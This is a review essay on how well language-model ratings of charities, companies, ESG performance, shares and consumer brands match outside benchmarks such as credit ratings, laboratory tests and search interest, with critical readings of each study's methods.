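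Perhaps a brief about investing a billion dollars leads a model to draw on writing about cost-effectiveness, while a casual question about animals does not. If so, a question's framing may matter more than how narrow it is. This is only a guess based on one prompt and three answers.

### Services with the ratings built in

Agreement with an evaluator means little when a service receives the evaluator's ratings directly. Charity Navigator announced that the AI search engine Perplexity integrates Charity Navigator's ratings and data on US non-profits. TestingCatalog's *Charity Navigator widgets enhance Perplexity's AI nonprofit search* reported the arrangement in December 2024.

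Perplexity has had access to Charity Navigator's ratings since that arrangement began. If its ranking of 50 US charities closely matches Charity Navigator's stars, the match shows mainly that the connection works. A poor match would be more informative, because it would mean that Perplexity did not use the ratings it had or gave more weight to something else. Agreement with GiveWell would still be informative, because the stars do not measure good done per dollar, although Perplexity could also find GiveWell's pages by searching.

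The same applies to Horizon AI Search, which Charity Navigator runs with Giving Compass, and to AskGive. AskGive is a chatbot that answers only from its operator's charity reports and other vetted material, according to BBB Wise Giving Alliance's *How We Built AskGive*.

### Rethink Priorities' advice on rating by model

A language model could also produce the ratings itself. Rethink Priorities advised Charity Navigator against this in 2024. It thought that judging cost-effectiveness directly was well beyond the models of the time. A model asked to assess a charity would probably not do the analysis, which involves finding the relevant trials, checking them for bias and estimating costs. Human evaluators also rely on information from conversations with experts and charity staff, which no model would have seen.

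A more realistic plan was to have the model look for simple signs of effectiveness, such as whether a charity works in poor countries, which diseases it treats and whether its website mentions evidence. Rethink Priorities expected models to detect these signs accurately, but doubted that they would predict impact. The system would underrate an effective charity in a rich country and overrate a badly run malaria charity. Charities could also learn which phrases raised their scores and add them to their websites. With so many charities, even a low error rate would produce many complaints, and donors might avoid charities that the system had underrated.

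Rethink Priorities recommended a short list of highly effective charities instead, drawn from existing and new research, with separate sections for different causes.

The researchers based this advice on about 100 hours of work, mostly reasoning from first principles. They did not run a model on any charities, consult outside experts or review the literature on automated methods. Some of their doubts about models now look dated, since GPT built a portfolio from sourced figures in Vota's test, and all the calculations in its appendix were correct. Other doubts still apply, since Gemini gave a detailed assessment of an organisation that does not exist, and Claude recommended funding a medical trial that had already taken place.

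Rethink Priorities also describes a two-stage check for this kind of rating system. First, people read the same documents as the model for several hundred charities and record the same signs, which would show whether the model reads accurately. Non-experts could do this. Then experts estimate the actual cost-effectiveness of many of those charities to test whether the model's scores predict it. The second stage is much more expensive because each estimate is a research project. GiveWell and Animal Charity Evaluators have already made some of these estimates, but mostly for charities that already looked promising, so a researcher would still need new estimates for ordinary and weak ones.

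## Companies: model scores against credit ratings, ESG ratings and share prices

A researcher can ask a model to rate a company in two ways. A *name-only* question gives just the company's name, as in "How likely is Ford to miss a debt payment in the next five years?", and the model has to answer from what it learned in training. A *document-based* question comes with an annual report, a set of accounts or the transcript of a call with investors, and the model rates the company from that. A model can do well on one task and badly on the other, because the first requires information about the company from training, which may be missing for a small parts maker, and the second requires reading financial documents correctly.

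Ordinary users are most likely to ask a chatbot name-only questions, such as whether a company is a safe borrower, without attaching any documents. Evidence is thinnest for these questions, because most published comparisons with credit and ESG ratings are document-based, and name-only studies of shares have mainly measured which companies models favour.

*Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026) is closer to a name-only test than most studies, because its models rated types of business rather than documents about particular ones. Five models sorted 39 categories of merchant, such as grocery stores, into five levels of risk. Four models' ratings correlated clearly with real transaction data: 0.77 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 0.69 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.61 for Grok 4 and 0.56 for GPT-5.1. But the significance levels published with these figures fit a sample of about 15 categories, not 39. With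 a sample of 15, the 95% interval runs from about 0.43 to 0.92 for Claude and from 0.07 to 0.83 for GPT-5.1, so the order of the models could easily be due to chance. Some models also put merchants with low measured risk in the highest-risk level.

### Forecasting changes in credit ratings

*Forecasting Credit Ratings* (Drinkall, Pierrehumbert and Zohren, 2024), the best-known early credit test, gave models up to four quarters of information about a US company, including its past Standard and Poor's ratings, figures from its accounts, economic data such as interest rates, and the part of its filings in which managers discuss the results. The models had to forecast whether the company's rating would rise, fall or stay the same in the next quarter.

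Because 93% of companies in the full data kept the same rating, Drinkall and colleagues cut the sample until the three outcomes were equally common, so random guessing would be right about 33% of the time. They tested the models on data from 2015 and 2016 and compared them with XGBoost, a conventional method that builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones.

| Information supplied | XGBoost | GPT-4o |
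|---|---|---|
| Numbers, including past ratings | 52.8% | 31.4% |
| Text of filings | 38.1% | 49.6% |
| Everything | 53.9% | 40.2% |

XGBoost beat GPT-4o by nearly 14 percentage points when both were given the text and the numbers. The gap was about 4 points when each used the information that suited it best. GPT-4o was much better than XGBoost at using the text, but it did no better than chance with the numbers, and adding them to the text made its forecasts worse. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also did best on text alone.

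XGBoost and GPT-4o were not compared on equal terms. XGBoost learned from labelled examples going back to 1994, while GPT-4o got instructions but no examples, because the filings were too long to fit several into one prompt. Drinkall and colleagues did train a small model, Llama-3 8B, on the examples, but this raised its accuracy only from 35.5% to 37.5% when given all the inputs. However, GPT-4o's training text runs to 2023 and may well have covered rating changes from 2015 and 2016, which should have helped it.

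When XGBoost had the numbers and GPT-4o had the text, at least one of them was right in 70% of cases. Drinkall and colleagues see this as evidence that the two pick up different signals. But at least one of two independent forecasters with the same accuracies would be right in 76% of cases, and no combination the researchers tried beat XGBoost with all the data.

GPT-4o dates from May 2024, so its trouble with tables of figures is weak evidence of how current models perform. GPT's error-free calculations in Vota's charity test are one sign that models have improved.

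More recent systems tend not to ask a language model for the rating directly. *CreditARF* (2025) uses a language model to extract information from annual reports and neural networks to combine it with financial data. Adding this information improved the predictions of several types of network. *CreditXAI* (2025) divides the analysis among several AI agents and uses past ratings as benchmarks, so a fair test would compare its predictions with simply repeating each company's previous rating.

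*Are Foundation Models Useful for Bankruptcy Prediction?* (2025) asked Llama-3.3-70B for its own estimates of companies' chances of bankruptcy. The estimates were poorly calibrated, meaning that among companies given a 10% chance, the share that failed could be quite different from 10%. A ranking can still be accurate when the estimates behind it are poorly calibrated, but the estimates also bunched at a few values, which leaves many companies tied.

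No published test against company credit ratings seems to have used a leading model from 2026.

### Downgrades after the training cutoff

*Anonymization and Information Loss* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a cleaner credit test, because its main test used only events from after the models' training cutoff. GPT-4o-mini, with a cutoff of October 2023, read 2,488 transcripts of earnings calls from November 2023 to December 2024. In these calls, managers present results and answer analysts' questions. The model estimated the probability of a downgrade from each transcript, and the researchers checked whether Standard and Poor's downgraded the company within the next twelve months.

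Companies that the model scored one standard deviation higher were 6.1 percentage points more likely to be downgraded, even after Wu and colleagues allowed for size, debt, profitability and two standard formulas for bankruptcy risk. So the scores contained information from the calls that those financial measures did not capture. But the researchers did not allow for credit spreads, and bond investors may already have known this information. GPT-4o and o3-mini, which have the same cutoff, gave similar results, though all three models are now old.

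Wu and colleagues also hid the companies' identities. If a transcript names the company, the model can combine what the managers say with what it already knows about it, which mixes the two tasks. In their example, an announcement of 10,000 layoffs suggests deeper trouble at a retailer close to bankruptcy, but may suggest good cost control at a very profitable technology company. Replacing the name and the number with placeholders makes the two announcements read the same.

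Hiding identities weakened the forecasts. The 6.1 points fell to 4.7 when ordinary software replaced names, places, dates and figures with placeholders, and to 4.9 when a language model masked the transcripts and, where necessary, paraphrased them. Because the masking removed financial figures as well as names, the drop does not show that the model had been relying on the companies' names. When the researchers left one type of detail visible at a time, figures and dates recovered much of the lost information, and so did the names of companies and people, but neither recovered all of it.

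The software also hid identities badly. GPT-4o-mini could still name the company in 67% of the transcripts that the software masked, compared with 9% of those that the language model masked. Yet the software's version lost slightly more, when it should have lost much less if recognising the company were the main advantage. Much of the loss may therefore come from missing figures and context rather than from hiding the company's identity.

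A downgrade is still an agency's opinion, so defaults would be a better outcome to predict, but they are rare. *Bankruptcy Prediction from 10-K Narratives* (2026) tested whether signs of stress in the text of annual reports help to predict bankruptcy within a year. Adding a score for these signs to five financial measures raised the share of bankrupt companies that fell in the riskiest tenth from 44% to 65%. The test sample contained only 34 bankruptcies, so this is a rise from 15 companies to 22.

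Credit spreads offer more data, and they can change before agencies change their ratings. *Predicting Credit Spreads and Ratings with Machine Learning* (2025) describes the case of Vanke, a Chinese property developer. The spreads on two of its bonds had risen sharply by early October 2023. Fitch downgraded the bonds on 17 October and Moody's on 24 November, while nine Chinese agencies kept them at AAA all year. A model that agreed with the agencies in early October would have matched ratings that investors no longer believed. One company chosen with hindsight can't show how often this happens, but it is a good reason to check the spread before treating a model's disagreement with an agency as a mistake.

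### ESG scores

The ESG tests are also based on documents. *The AI Annotator* (2025) used sustainability reports from 18 clubs in Europe's five biggest football leagues. Three researchers read each report and scored it from 0 to 3 on 11 topics, such as clean energy and waste, using criteria from the organisation Sport Positive. They then discussed their differences and agreed on final scores. The models scored the same reports using the same criteria, but with the clubs' names replaced by "Club A" to "Club R".

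GPT-4o gave exactly the agreed score about 56% of the time, compared with 39% for Llama-3-70B and 34% for Qwen-2-72B. Asking GPT-4o to check its own answers raised its rate to 58%, or about four more correct scores out of 198. Checking also reduced the rate of hallucinations, which here include invented facts and failures to follow the scoring instructions, from 16% to 10%.

With five possible scores, random guessing would be right 20% of the time, and always giving the most common score would do better. GPT-4o's average error was 0.6 points, so many of its misses were fairly close. It was right 68% of the time when it reported high confidence and 39% when it reported low confidence, but the other two models were least accurate when they reported high confidence.

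Unlike in most comparisons with published ratings, GPT-4o could hardly have been repeating the scores from training, because the researchers produced them for the study and the clubs' names were hidden. But the test shows only whether a model can apply a scoring guide to a report as a careful person would, not whether it can judge how green a club is. A club that writes well about its waste could score better than one that produces less waste. Matches on single topics also don't show whether the model would have ranked the 18 clubs correctly.

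All three models date from mid-2024, and results varied with the report's language and the interface used. GPT-4o matched 63% of scores on English reports but only 46% on German ones. With identical prompts and reports, it matched 48% through the ordinary chat interface, eight points fewer than through the developer interface.

Yang and Chen (2026), in *ESGLens*, tried to predict the commercial ESG scores of the London Stock Exchange Group (LSEG), a financial data company, from company reports. They used about 300 reports from US-listed companies for the 2022 fiscal year. ChatGPT found and summarised the passages relevant to five environmental reporting guidelines. Yang and Chen then converted each summary into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and trained a neural network to predict LSEG's score from those numbers. The predictions correlated with the actual scores at 0.48.

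That looks close to the average correlation of 0.54 that Berg and colleagues found between professional ESG raters, but the comparison makes the system look better than it is. The network learned from LSEG's own scores, so it should have matched them better than a rival rater that forms its own view of each company. The 0.48 measures how much of LSEG's scoring someone can recover from summaries of environmental text, not ChatGPT's own opinion of the companies, which nobody asked for. The summaries left out most of what goes into LSEG's overall score, which also covers social matters and governance.

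Yang and Chen checked ten claims about energy use that ChatGPT had extracted and found that two were near-copies of examples in the prompt, with new page numbers. Both mistakes would be hard to spot without opening the report. The project began in late 2024, so this result is weak evidence about current models.

The newest models appear in a study of ten large Japanese companies. Kokubu (2026), in *Limited Marginal Benefit of Reasoning-Heavy LLM Deployment in ESG Narrative Scoring*, gave GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro 20 to 30 extracts from each company's reports. The models scored each company from 1 to 5 on its emissions targets, tracking of progress and use of outside standards. Only GPT-5.5 reasoned step by step before answering. Its scores differed from the other models' by 0.38 points on average, and it cost more than five times as much as the other three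 combined.

Kokubu concludes that step-by-step reasoning does not materially improve the scores. But the study found only that the scores were similar, and without an outside rating it can't establish whether they were equally good. The figures would look much the same if the other three models made the same mistakes and GPT-5.5 corrected some of them. The companies' average scores across the four models also ranged only from 3.33, for the electricity company TEPCO, to 5.00, for Toyota, so most of the order depends on small differences. Kokubu also notes that the scores concern what companies disclose, and that a model cannot detect greenwashing from the disclosures alone.

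Current models have still not been tested against a commercial ESG rating. Anyone who runs such a test will need to choose the rating carefully, because two of MSCI's own overall scores for the same companies have a rank correlation of only 0.48 (*Beyond Marginal Risk*, 2026).

### Which shares models favour

Most research on investment advice has instead tested whether models favour some companies regardless of the evidence. In *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation*, Zhi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked seven models from 2024 or earlier for advice without giving them any documents. The 16,200 prompts covered shares, mutual funds, cryptocurrencies and savings accounts, and varied the budget, the length of the investment, the investor's tolerance for risk and the state of the market.

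The advice was highly concentrated. Zhi and colleagues measured it with the *Gini index*, which is 0 if a model recommends every product equally and close to 1 if nearly everything goes to a few. The index averaged 0.95 for the amounts that models recommended investing in shares. Microsoft was among the top three shares for all seven models, and Apple was among the top two for six. Alibaba's Qwen-Plus put 32% of all the money into Apple. GPT-4o recommended Microsoft in about four answers out of five. Telling the models to be fair reduced the index by only 0.05 on average, though it had more effect on GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.5 Flash.

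A high Gini index doesn't by itself show that a model gave bad advice. An index fund that holds companies in proportion to their market value would also have a high Gini index, because it puts far more into Apple than into a small manufacturer. But a third of the money in one company is much more than any broad index fund would hold, which suggests that some of these models gave poorly diversified advice. To show that a model overrates Apple, a researcher would have to compare its recommendations with Apple's share of the market or with what happened to Apple afterwards.

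The index also depends on how many rarely mentioned shares a model names. Claude 3.5 Sonnet named 2,961 different shares and Gemini 1.5 Flash only 278, yet their index scores were similar, at 0.91 and 0.94.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, Not Your View*, tried to isolate the effect of a company's identity by giving models balanced evidence for buying and selling its shares. They chose 427 companies that had been in the S&P 500 for five years. For each one, Gemini 2.5 Pro generated equal numbers of fictional reasons to buy and to sell, such as a product launch, and each reason predicted a 5% price change. Six other models then had to choose "buy" or "sell" ten times per company, with the reasons in a random order. Because the evidence was balanced, Lee and colleagues attribute any consistent choice to the model's existing bias for or against the company.

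The leaning score is the difference between the number of "buy" and "sell" answers, divided by ten, ignoring the sign. Nine "buy" answers and one "sell" give 0.8, and so do one "buy" and nine "sell". A model that chose by coin toss would average about 0.25 rather than zero, because ten tosses usually don't split evenly.

By this measure, Llama 4 Scout leaned strongly in every sector, from 0.75 for makers of everyday consumer goods to 0.96 for energy. GPT-4.1 scored between 0.34 and 0.48, not far above what a coin toss would score. No sector scored highest for every model. The pattern was clearer for company size. DeepSeek-V3 averaged 0.86 for the largest quarter of the companies and 0.67 for the smallest, and three other models' scores also differed significantly between size groups.

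Lee and colleagues' score ignores whether a model favours buying or selling, so their figures don't establish their conclusion that most of the models prefer large companies. DeepSeek-V3 was more consistent about large companies, but its consistent answer for some of them could have been to sell. A safer reading is that models give more consistent answers about companies that appear more often in their training text. Lee and colleagues suggest a similar cause, which they call a "popularity effect".

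In their test of investment style, the models chose between an argument that a recent price trend would continue and a *contrarian* argument that it would reverse. The two sides argued for buying equally often, so a general tendency to say "buy" could not explain the result. All six models chose the contrarian side more often, though for two of them the difference could be due to chance.

When Lee and colleagues gave a model only evidence against its earlier choice, it nearly always switched. When they gave it evidence on both sides, it often kept its choice, even if most of the evidence was against it. In the test of styles, most models switched less than 60% of the time even when the opposing evidence predicted a 15% price change and the supporting evidence only 5%. This is worrying for document-based ratings, because a model's existing preference for or against a company can outweigh the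 documents.

Still, the evidence for and against each company may not have been perfectly balanced, because each company had its own invented stories. If the reasons to buy one were more convincing than the reasons to sell it, the model would favour it even without a prior opinion. Swapping the stories between companies would test this. The models are also well over a year old, and Lee and colleagues point out that models that reason step by step might just add up the predicted price changes.

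Both studies measure how far a model leans towards particular companies, which doesn't show whether its judgments are accurate. The evidence is invented, so there is no correct answer to check the model against, and someone who leaned towards Microsoft when the evidence was evenly balanced might have had good reasons.

### Share prices and later returns

Later events could show whether a leaning is a bias or a sound judgement. A researcher could record which shares a model favours and check their performance a year later. If they do clearly better than similar shares, the leaning probably reflected useful information. The researcher could also record which borrowers the model rates as risky, then count the downgrades and defaults. As in the downgrade test, the outcomes have to come after the training cutoff.

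Share prices are a poor standard for judging which companies are good. The price of one share means nothing by itself, since it depends on how many shares the company has issued. The total value of the shares mostly reflects the company's size. Returns, the percentage gains or losses to investors, are comparable between companies, but they reflect unexpected news about a company more than its quality, because the price already includes what investors expect.

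Suppose investors pay $100 for a share in an excellent company and expect it to be worth $110 in a year. They pay $10 for a share in a struggling company and expect it to be worth $11. Leaving aside differences in risk, both have an expected return of 10%. A year later, the excellent company has done slightly worse than expected and its shares are at $105, a return of 5%. The struggling company has done slightly better than expected and its shares are at $13, a return of 30%. A model that ranked the excellent company higher was right, but a comparison with returns would count its ranking as wrong.

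Returns are also very noisy. *What Language Models Add to Healthcare-Equity Rankings* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at an investment firm that ranks US healthcare shares every month. The rankings from its full version, which combines price history with accounts and other data, had a correlation of 0.30 with returns over the next twelve months. The correlation fell to 0.09 after an adjustment for simple features such as share price and trading volume.

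Professionals may find a correlation of 0.09 useful because they can apply it to hundreds of shares every month, but a researcher with 40 companies could not detect it. By the Fisher method, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.09 excludes zero only with about 475 companies or more. The number needed in practice is higher, because shares in the same industry rise and fall together, so 475 companies provide less information than 475 independent cases.

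The same system shows that returns can reveal little about a model's quality. Fu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-2, a tiny model from 2019 that they trained for the task, rate the same daily summaries of company news. In the months before Claude's training cutoff, Claude's ratings correlated with the next month's returns at 0.020 and GPT-2's at 0.016. Claude very likely understands medical news better than GPT-2 does. The difference probably doesn't show because monthly returns depend so much on other things, or because investors had already acted on the news. Counting how much coverage a company received, and how recent it was, improved the system's rankings, while the models' ratings of the text added nothing.

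Fu and colleagues also gave GPT-5.4-mini the same kinds of price, accounting and news data that the system used, and asked it to estimate how 300 companies would rank by return over the next twelve months. With names and dates hidden, its estimates had an adjusted correlation with returns of 0.078, compared with 0.096 for a ranking of the same companies based on price and trading data alone, and 0.183 for the full system. As in the 2024 credit study, the conventional method made better use of the numerical data than the language model did.

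Adding the names and dates raised the unadjusted correlation by 0.025 before the training cutoff and by 0.008 after it. The model would produce this pattern if it had memorized some of the outcomes in training, although its instructions were to use only the data supplied. However, the difference between the two gains could be chance. The later period also does not rule out memorization, because all of its twelve-month windows began before the cutoff and the training data may cover part of each one.

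Even rankings built from documents may mostly reflect which company the documents are about. In another experiment, Fu and colleagues ranked companies using numerical representations of their recent news, social media posts and scientific records. They then shuffled each company's text between months, so that a ranking for March might use news from another year. The shuffled text predicted returns about as well as the correctly dated text. The predictions evidently relied on lasting traits of each company, such as its specialty or size, rather than its latest news.

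Fu and colleagues collected much of their data in June 2026, for companies that were still listed then. The sample therefore left out companies that had gone bankrupt or left the stock market, which a good judge of companies should have ranked near the bottom. Researchers running tests of this kind can avoid this gap by fixing the list at the start and keeping every company on it, whatever happens later.

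Later downgrades, defaults and changes in credit spreads are a better test of a financial safety ranking than share returns, because they concern the ability to repay debt. A researcher could record a model's name-only ranking of several hundred borrowers now, along with their current credit ratings and spreads, and check all three against what happens over the next two years. If the model's ranking adds nothing to what the spreads already predict, it is no help to an investor who follows the bond market, though it might still be useful to someone who would never look up a credit spread.

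## Brands and products: model recommendations against tests and surveys

Household products are in one way easier to rate than companies or charities, because a laboratory can test them. Three consumer organisations have checked chatbots' recommendations against their own ratings. None asked a chatbot to rank every product the organisation had rated, so the checks provide examples of good and bad advice but no correlations. All three sell access to their ratings, which gives them an interest in finding fault with a free alternative.

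### Three-row SUVs and the Lexus GX

In 2026 Consumer Reports journalist Keith Barry asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, "What's the most reliable 3-row SUV?" Their answers can be compared with Consumer Reports' own predicted reliability scores, which are out of 100. According to Consumer Reports' *Can You Use AI to Help You Buy a Car?*, the chatbots almost always recommended the Toyota Grand Highlander Hybrid, which Consumer Reports also considers very reliable. But they also suggested the Lexus GX, Kia Telluride, Buick Enclave and Hyundai Palisade, which are all well below the top of its reliability ratings. Claude ranked some unreliable cars above more reliable ones. ChatGPT recommended a 2026 Cadillac XT6, although Cadillac had dropped the model in the US in 2025, and a Lexus TX350h, which does not exist.

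Barry gives no counts, so a reader can't tell whether the Buick Enclave appeared once or in half the answers.

Gemini's output listed Consumer Reports reliability scores of 100/100 for the Lexus GX, but the real score was 46/100, among the lowest for any Lexus. The output cited an older Autoblog article about used SUVs, which drew on data from several sources, including Consumer Reports. Gemini had summarised the article wrongly and applied the result to new cars.

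Gemini cited Consumer Reports' rating of the GX but got the number wrong. A comparison of rankings would count this as a disagreement between the two about the car, even though Gemini had not made its own assessment. The mistake is a failed lookup, so it is little evidence of how well Gemini would judge repair records. Barry found that answers improved when he told the chatbots to use only primary sources.

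### Tests by CHOICE and Which?

In an earlier test, in October 2024, the Australian consumer organisation CHOICE asked the free versions of ChatGPT and Meta AI for five good products in each of several household categories. CHOICE's *Can you trust AI to recommend products?* lists five of the most dubious suggestions. ChatGPT recommended a robot vacuum cleaner that had scored 25% for picking up pet hair, an air fryer that had scored 60% on frozen chips and a video doorbell that had scored 40% for sound quality. Meta AI recommended a bassinet and a portable cot that had failed CHOICE's safety tests. The companies behind the bassinet and cot disputed those failures, citing passes from other laboratories.

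These were chosen as bad cases, and CHOICE acknowledges that the chatbots sometimes named good products. The air fryer came third from last on chips among 37 models, but its overall result was mid-range. A random pick of five models would have about a 36% chance of including at least one of the three worst on chips. The chance of including a model that scored poorly on at least one measure would be higher, because CHOICE scores each product on several. The safety failures are more serious, but they also don't show how often the chatbots made such mistakes.

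Morgan, in *AI told us to buy these 8 products*, describes how Which?, a British consumer organisation, tested the free version of ChatGPT with three kinds of request in each of 20 product categories: one with no price limit, one with a price limit and one for a particular feature. Which? experts thought that fewer than half of the searches they analysed had produced a good set of recommendations. The worst picks included a child car seat that Which? had already issued a safety alert about and a cordless vacuum cleaner with a test score of 36%.

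Morgan also gives average scores for everything ChatGPT recommended in two categories, 58% for cordless vacuum cleaners and 53% for soundbars. These averages are more informative than the worst cases, but Morgan doesn't give the typical Which? test score for comparable products, such as cordless vacuum cleaners under £200. Without that figure, readers can't tell whether ChatGPT's picks were better or worse than a random choice.

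Comparing test scores would have missed some of the problems. ChatGPT recommended the Google Pixel 4a phone, which had a respectable score of 64% but whose guaranteed security updates had ended in August 2023. Outside ratings can also be old. Which? criticised one smoke alarm that it had first tested 11 years earlier, assuming the alarm had not changed since.

A better test would be to ask a current model to compare all 37 air fryers in pairs, and to correlate the results with the laboratory scores. Consumer organisations already have the data for this.

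### Forum suggestions and stated requirements

Laboratory tests are expensive, so researchers have also tried cheaper standards. For *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?*, Hallak, Ziser and Chechik (2026) took requests for advice posted on Reddit in early 2019: 800 about cars, 800 about laptops and 226 about headphones. They gave these requests to seven models and checked whether each model's pick matched a product that Reddit users had named in reply. Depending on the model and the type of product, 15% to 27% of the picks matched any named product, and only 4% to 10% matched the one with the most support.

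A mismatch is not necessarily an error, so the recommendations may be better than these poor figures suggest. If one person suggests a Toyota Sienna and the model suggests a Honda Odyssey, both minivans may suit the family that asked. The Reddit replies are also a weak standard. A typical request had only three to five replies, with hardly any votes, and the software that extracted product names could pick up products that people had warned against. The models are also years newer than the requests, so they could recommend products that weren't yet on sale in 2019.

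Hallak and colleagues then showed six models their own car recommendation next to one from Reddit, without revealing the source of either. The models chose the Reddit car regardless of the order in only 2% to 6.5% of cases. Overlooking a car they would have preferred therefore doesn't explain most of the models' disagreement with Reddit. The result doesn't show whose recommendation was better, because a model could consistently prefer worse cars.

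A more objective check is whether a recommendation meets the buyer's stated requirements. In 149 of the car requests, the buyer specified a type of transmission or which wheels the engine should drive. Hallak and colleagues compared the models' 3,129 answers to these requests with official and manufacturers' records, and confirmed that 356 met the requirement and 34 broke it. Half of the 34 came from Mistral-14B, a small model, and none came from GPT-5 or Claude Opus. But the other 2,739 answers, nearly nine in ten, were unresolved or fell into other categories, often because the answer didn't identify the exact version of the car. GPT-5 and Claude Opus may therefore have made mistakes that the check didn't catch. Meeting the stated requirements also doesn't guarantee that a car is reliable.

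In another test, the models chose among four products for a shopping search. One product was labeled an exact match and the other three were labeled irrelevant. Claude chose the match 74% of the time and GPT-5 70%, compared with 25% for guessing. Some misses may be due to wrong labels or to product titles that the researchers had shortened.

### Brand Recommendation Probability and Mean Reciprocal Rank

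Most research on brands has measured which ones models name, not whether the products are good. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (Malthouse, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses two such measures. Brand Recommendation Probability (BRP@5) is the share of answers that include a brand among the first five named. Mean Reciprocal Rank (MRR) also reflects the brand's position. A brand gets 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, and 0 if it is absent. Its MRR is the average over all answers.

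Suppose a researcher asks a model four times to recommend drill brands. Brand X ranks first, second and fourth in the first three answers and is missing from the last. Brand Y ranks third every time.

- X has a BRP@5 of 3 ÷ 4 = 75% and an MRR of (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 0) ÷ 4 = 0.44
- Y has a BRP@5 of 4 ÷ 4 = 100% and an MRR of (1/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/3) ÷ 4 = 0.33

Y appears more often, but X has the higher MRR because a first place counts three times as much as a third. The difference between first and second is ten times the difference between fourth and fifth. This weighting makes sense if shoppers mostly look at the first name or two, but BRP is more useful to a researcher who cares about the whole list.

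Malthouse and colleagues tested six models, two each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They turned web search off and asked each model to name up to five brands in each of five categories: cordless drills, hiking jackets, coffee makers, cat food and boat cruises. Each model answered 40 times per category, producing 1,200 lists in total.

The list of competing brands came mainly from outside sources, so that it could show which ones the models left out. The models never named many large brands, including Craftsman and Black+Decker for drills, L.L.Bean and Eddie Bauer for jackets, and Braun and Philips for coffee makers. DeWalt, Milwaukee, Makita, Bosch and Ryobi drills all had a BRP@5 of 100%. Since each list held only five names, all 240 drill lists must have contained these same five brands. Their MRRs still differed, and DeWalt's was the highest.

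### Search interest, salience and quality

Malthouse and colleagues collected five measures of visibility to see what the recommended brands had in common: advertising spending, press mentions, online conversation, Google searches and visits to Wikipedia pages. All five correlated positively with MRR. Google searches had a correlation of 0.63 and remained the strongest predictor in a model that included all five measures and allowed for differences between categories, followed by online conversation. Wikipedia visits and advertising added almost nothing. For brands, Google searches are therefore probably a harder prominence baseline to beat than Wikipedia visits.

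The figure of 0.63 has a 95% interval of about 0.48 to 0.75, based on the 82 brands in the regression. Malthouse and colleagues scaled the search figures to a different reference brand in each category, so a drill brand's figure isn't comparable with a cruise line's. Figures within a category are comparable, so the regression is better evidence than the simple correlation.

The models' choices matched up less well with *salience*, a survey measure from the market research firm Kantar of how readily a brand comes to mind. Carnival and Royal Caribbean, the two most salient cruise lines, ranked high. But Viking also did well with a salience of only 70, while Disney Cruise Line had a salience of 111 but an MRR of only 0.015. In drills and hiking jackets, the models seemed to favour expensive brands such as Milwaukee and Arc'teryx over mass-market ones.

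Malthouse and colleagues conclude that there is very limited evidence of bias towards popular brands. They base this on a visual comparison, showing salience as the size of the circles in their charts and giving no correlation between it and MRR. Salience was also available mainly for leading brands, and a narrow range weakens any relationship. The drill survey dated from September 2022. The researchers also added brands to their list that models had named in preliminary trials. Some of these would have a small market presence, which would make popularity look less important than it is.

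*The Popular Get More Popular* (Monaco, Lenti and Pierri, 2026), a study of the Italian market, broadly agrees with Malthouse and colleagues that models name brands that people search for, although its title seems to contradict their findings. Monaco, Lenti and Pierri collected 19,200 answers about insurance, travel, fashion and beauty, and sport from GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Perplexity, and report a persistent bias towards popular brands. They define popularity by the number of Google searches for a brand's name, which is close to what Malthouse and colleagues call search interest.

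In Italy, the relationship between searches for a brand and mentions of it was fairly weak, with a rank correlation of at most 0.47 in any combination of model, sector and search setting. A brand with ten times as many searches appeared in about 0.9 more answers out of 100, practically the same with web search on or off. One reason may be that the model sometimes chooses brands before it gets any search results. Among travel brands in GPT's answers, 45% of the most popular fifth were already in its first search query, compared with 7% of the least popular fifth.

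Monaco and colleagues included only brands that at least one model had named five or more times, so their correlations exclude established brands that models leave out. Their results may also reflect some models' tendency to favour brands from their developers' own countries.

Neither study can show whether popular brands deserve their places. People may search for DeWalt drills because the drills are good, in which case a model that judged drills perfectly would also favour DeWalt. Craftsman's absence is a mistake only if its drills are better than some that the models named. To find out, we would need test scores for the same brands. Experiments that replace a real brand name with an invented one can at least show whether the name itself affects a model's recommendations.

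Describing the buyer in more detail changes which brands the models recommend. Malthouse and colleagues wrote 20 requests for drills from imaginary customers, such as a weekend builder who learns from YouTube, and 20 for hiking jackets. With these requests, Craftsman's BRP@5 rose from 0% to 35%, and L.L.Bean's from 0% to 5%. When the researchers added phrases from the brands' own marketing, the figures rose to 81% and 89%. The models evidently had information about both brands that the shorter question did not bring out. But a model can link a brand to its own advertising language even if the brand's products are poor.

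Monaco and colleagues found a similar but smaller effect. When they described the buyer before asking the question, the advantage of frequently searched brands fell by roughly a tenth to a fifth.

### How often the same list comes back

The drill lists contained the same five names every time, but ordinary chatbot users see much more variation. Rand Fishkin of the market research company SparkToro and Patrick O'Donnell of Gumshoe.ai, which tracks brands in AI answers, recruited 600 volunteers to ask ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI search 12 questions. Communicate Online's *AI brand recommendations vary, marketers warned on tracking tools* reports that the volunteers collected 2,961 responses, which differed in the brands named, their order and their number. Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query* reports that ChatGPT or Google had less than a 1 in 100 chance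 of giving the same list of brands twice.

Requiring two lists to match exactly is a demanding standard, because a single changed name makes a different list. Suppose a chatbot always names the same three brands and adds two more at random from a group of 15. There are 105 possible pairs, so any two of its lists would have only a 1 in 105 chance of matching, even though three of the five names never change. SparkToro draws a similar distinction in a later post, calling rankings in AI answers probably nonsense but counts of a brand's appearances over many prompts and runs surprisingly useful.

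The different set-ups probably explain much of the contrast with the drill lists. Malthouse and colleagues fixed the wording, turned search off, limited the list to five names and merged different names for the same brand. Writing about drills may also focus on five companies more than writing about other markets does. Researchers comparing open recommendations with test scores should therefore use BRP or MRR over many answers, and treat the order of any single list as mostly noise.

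### Public perception and tested quality

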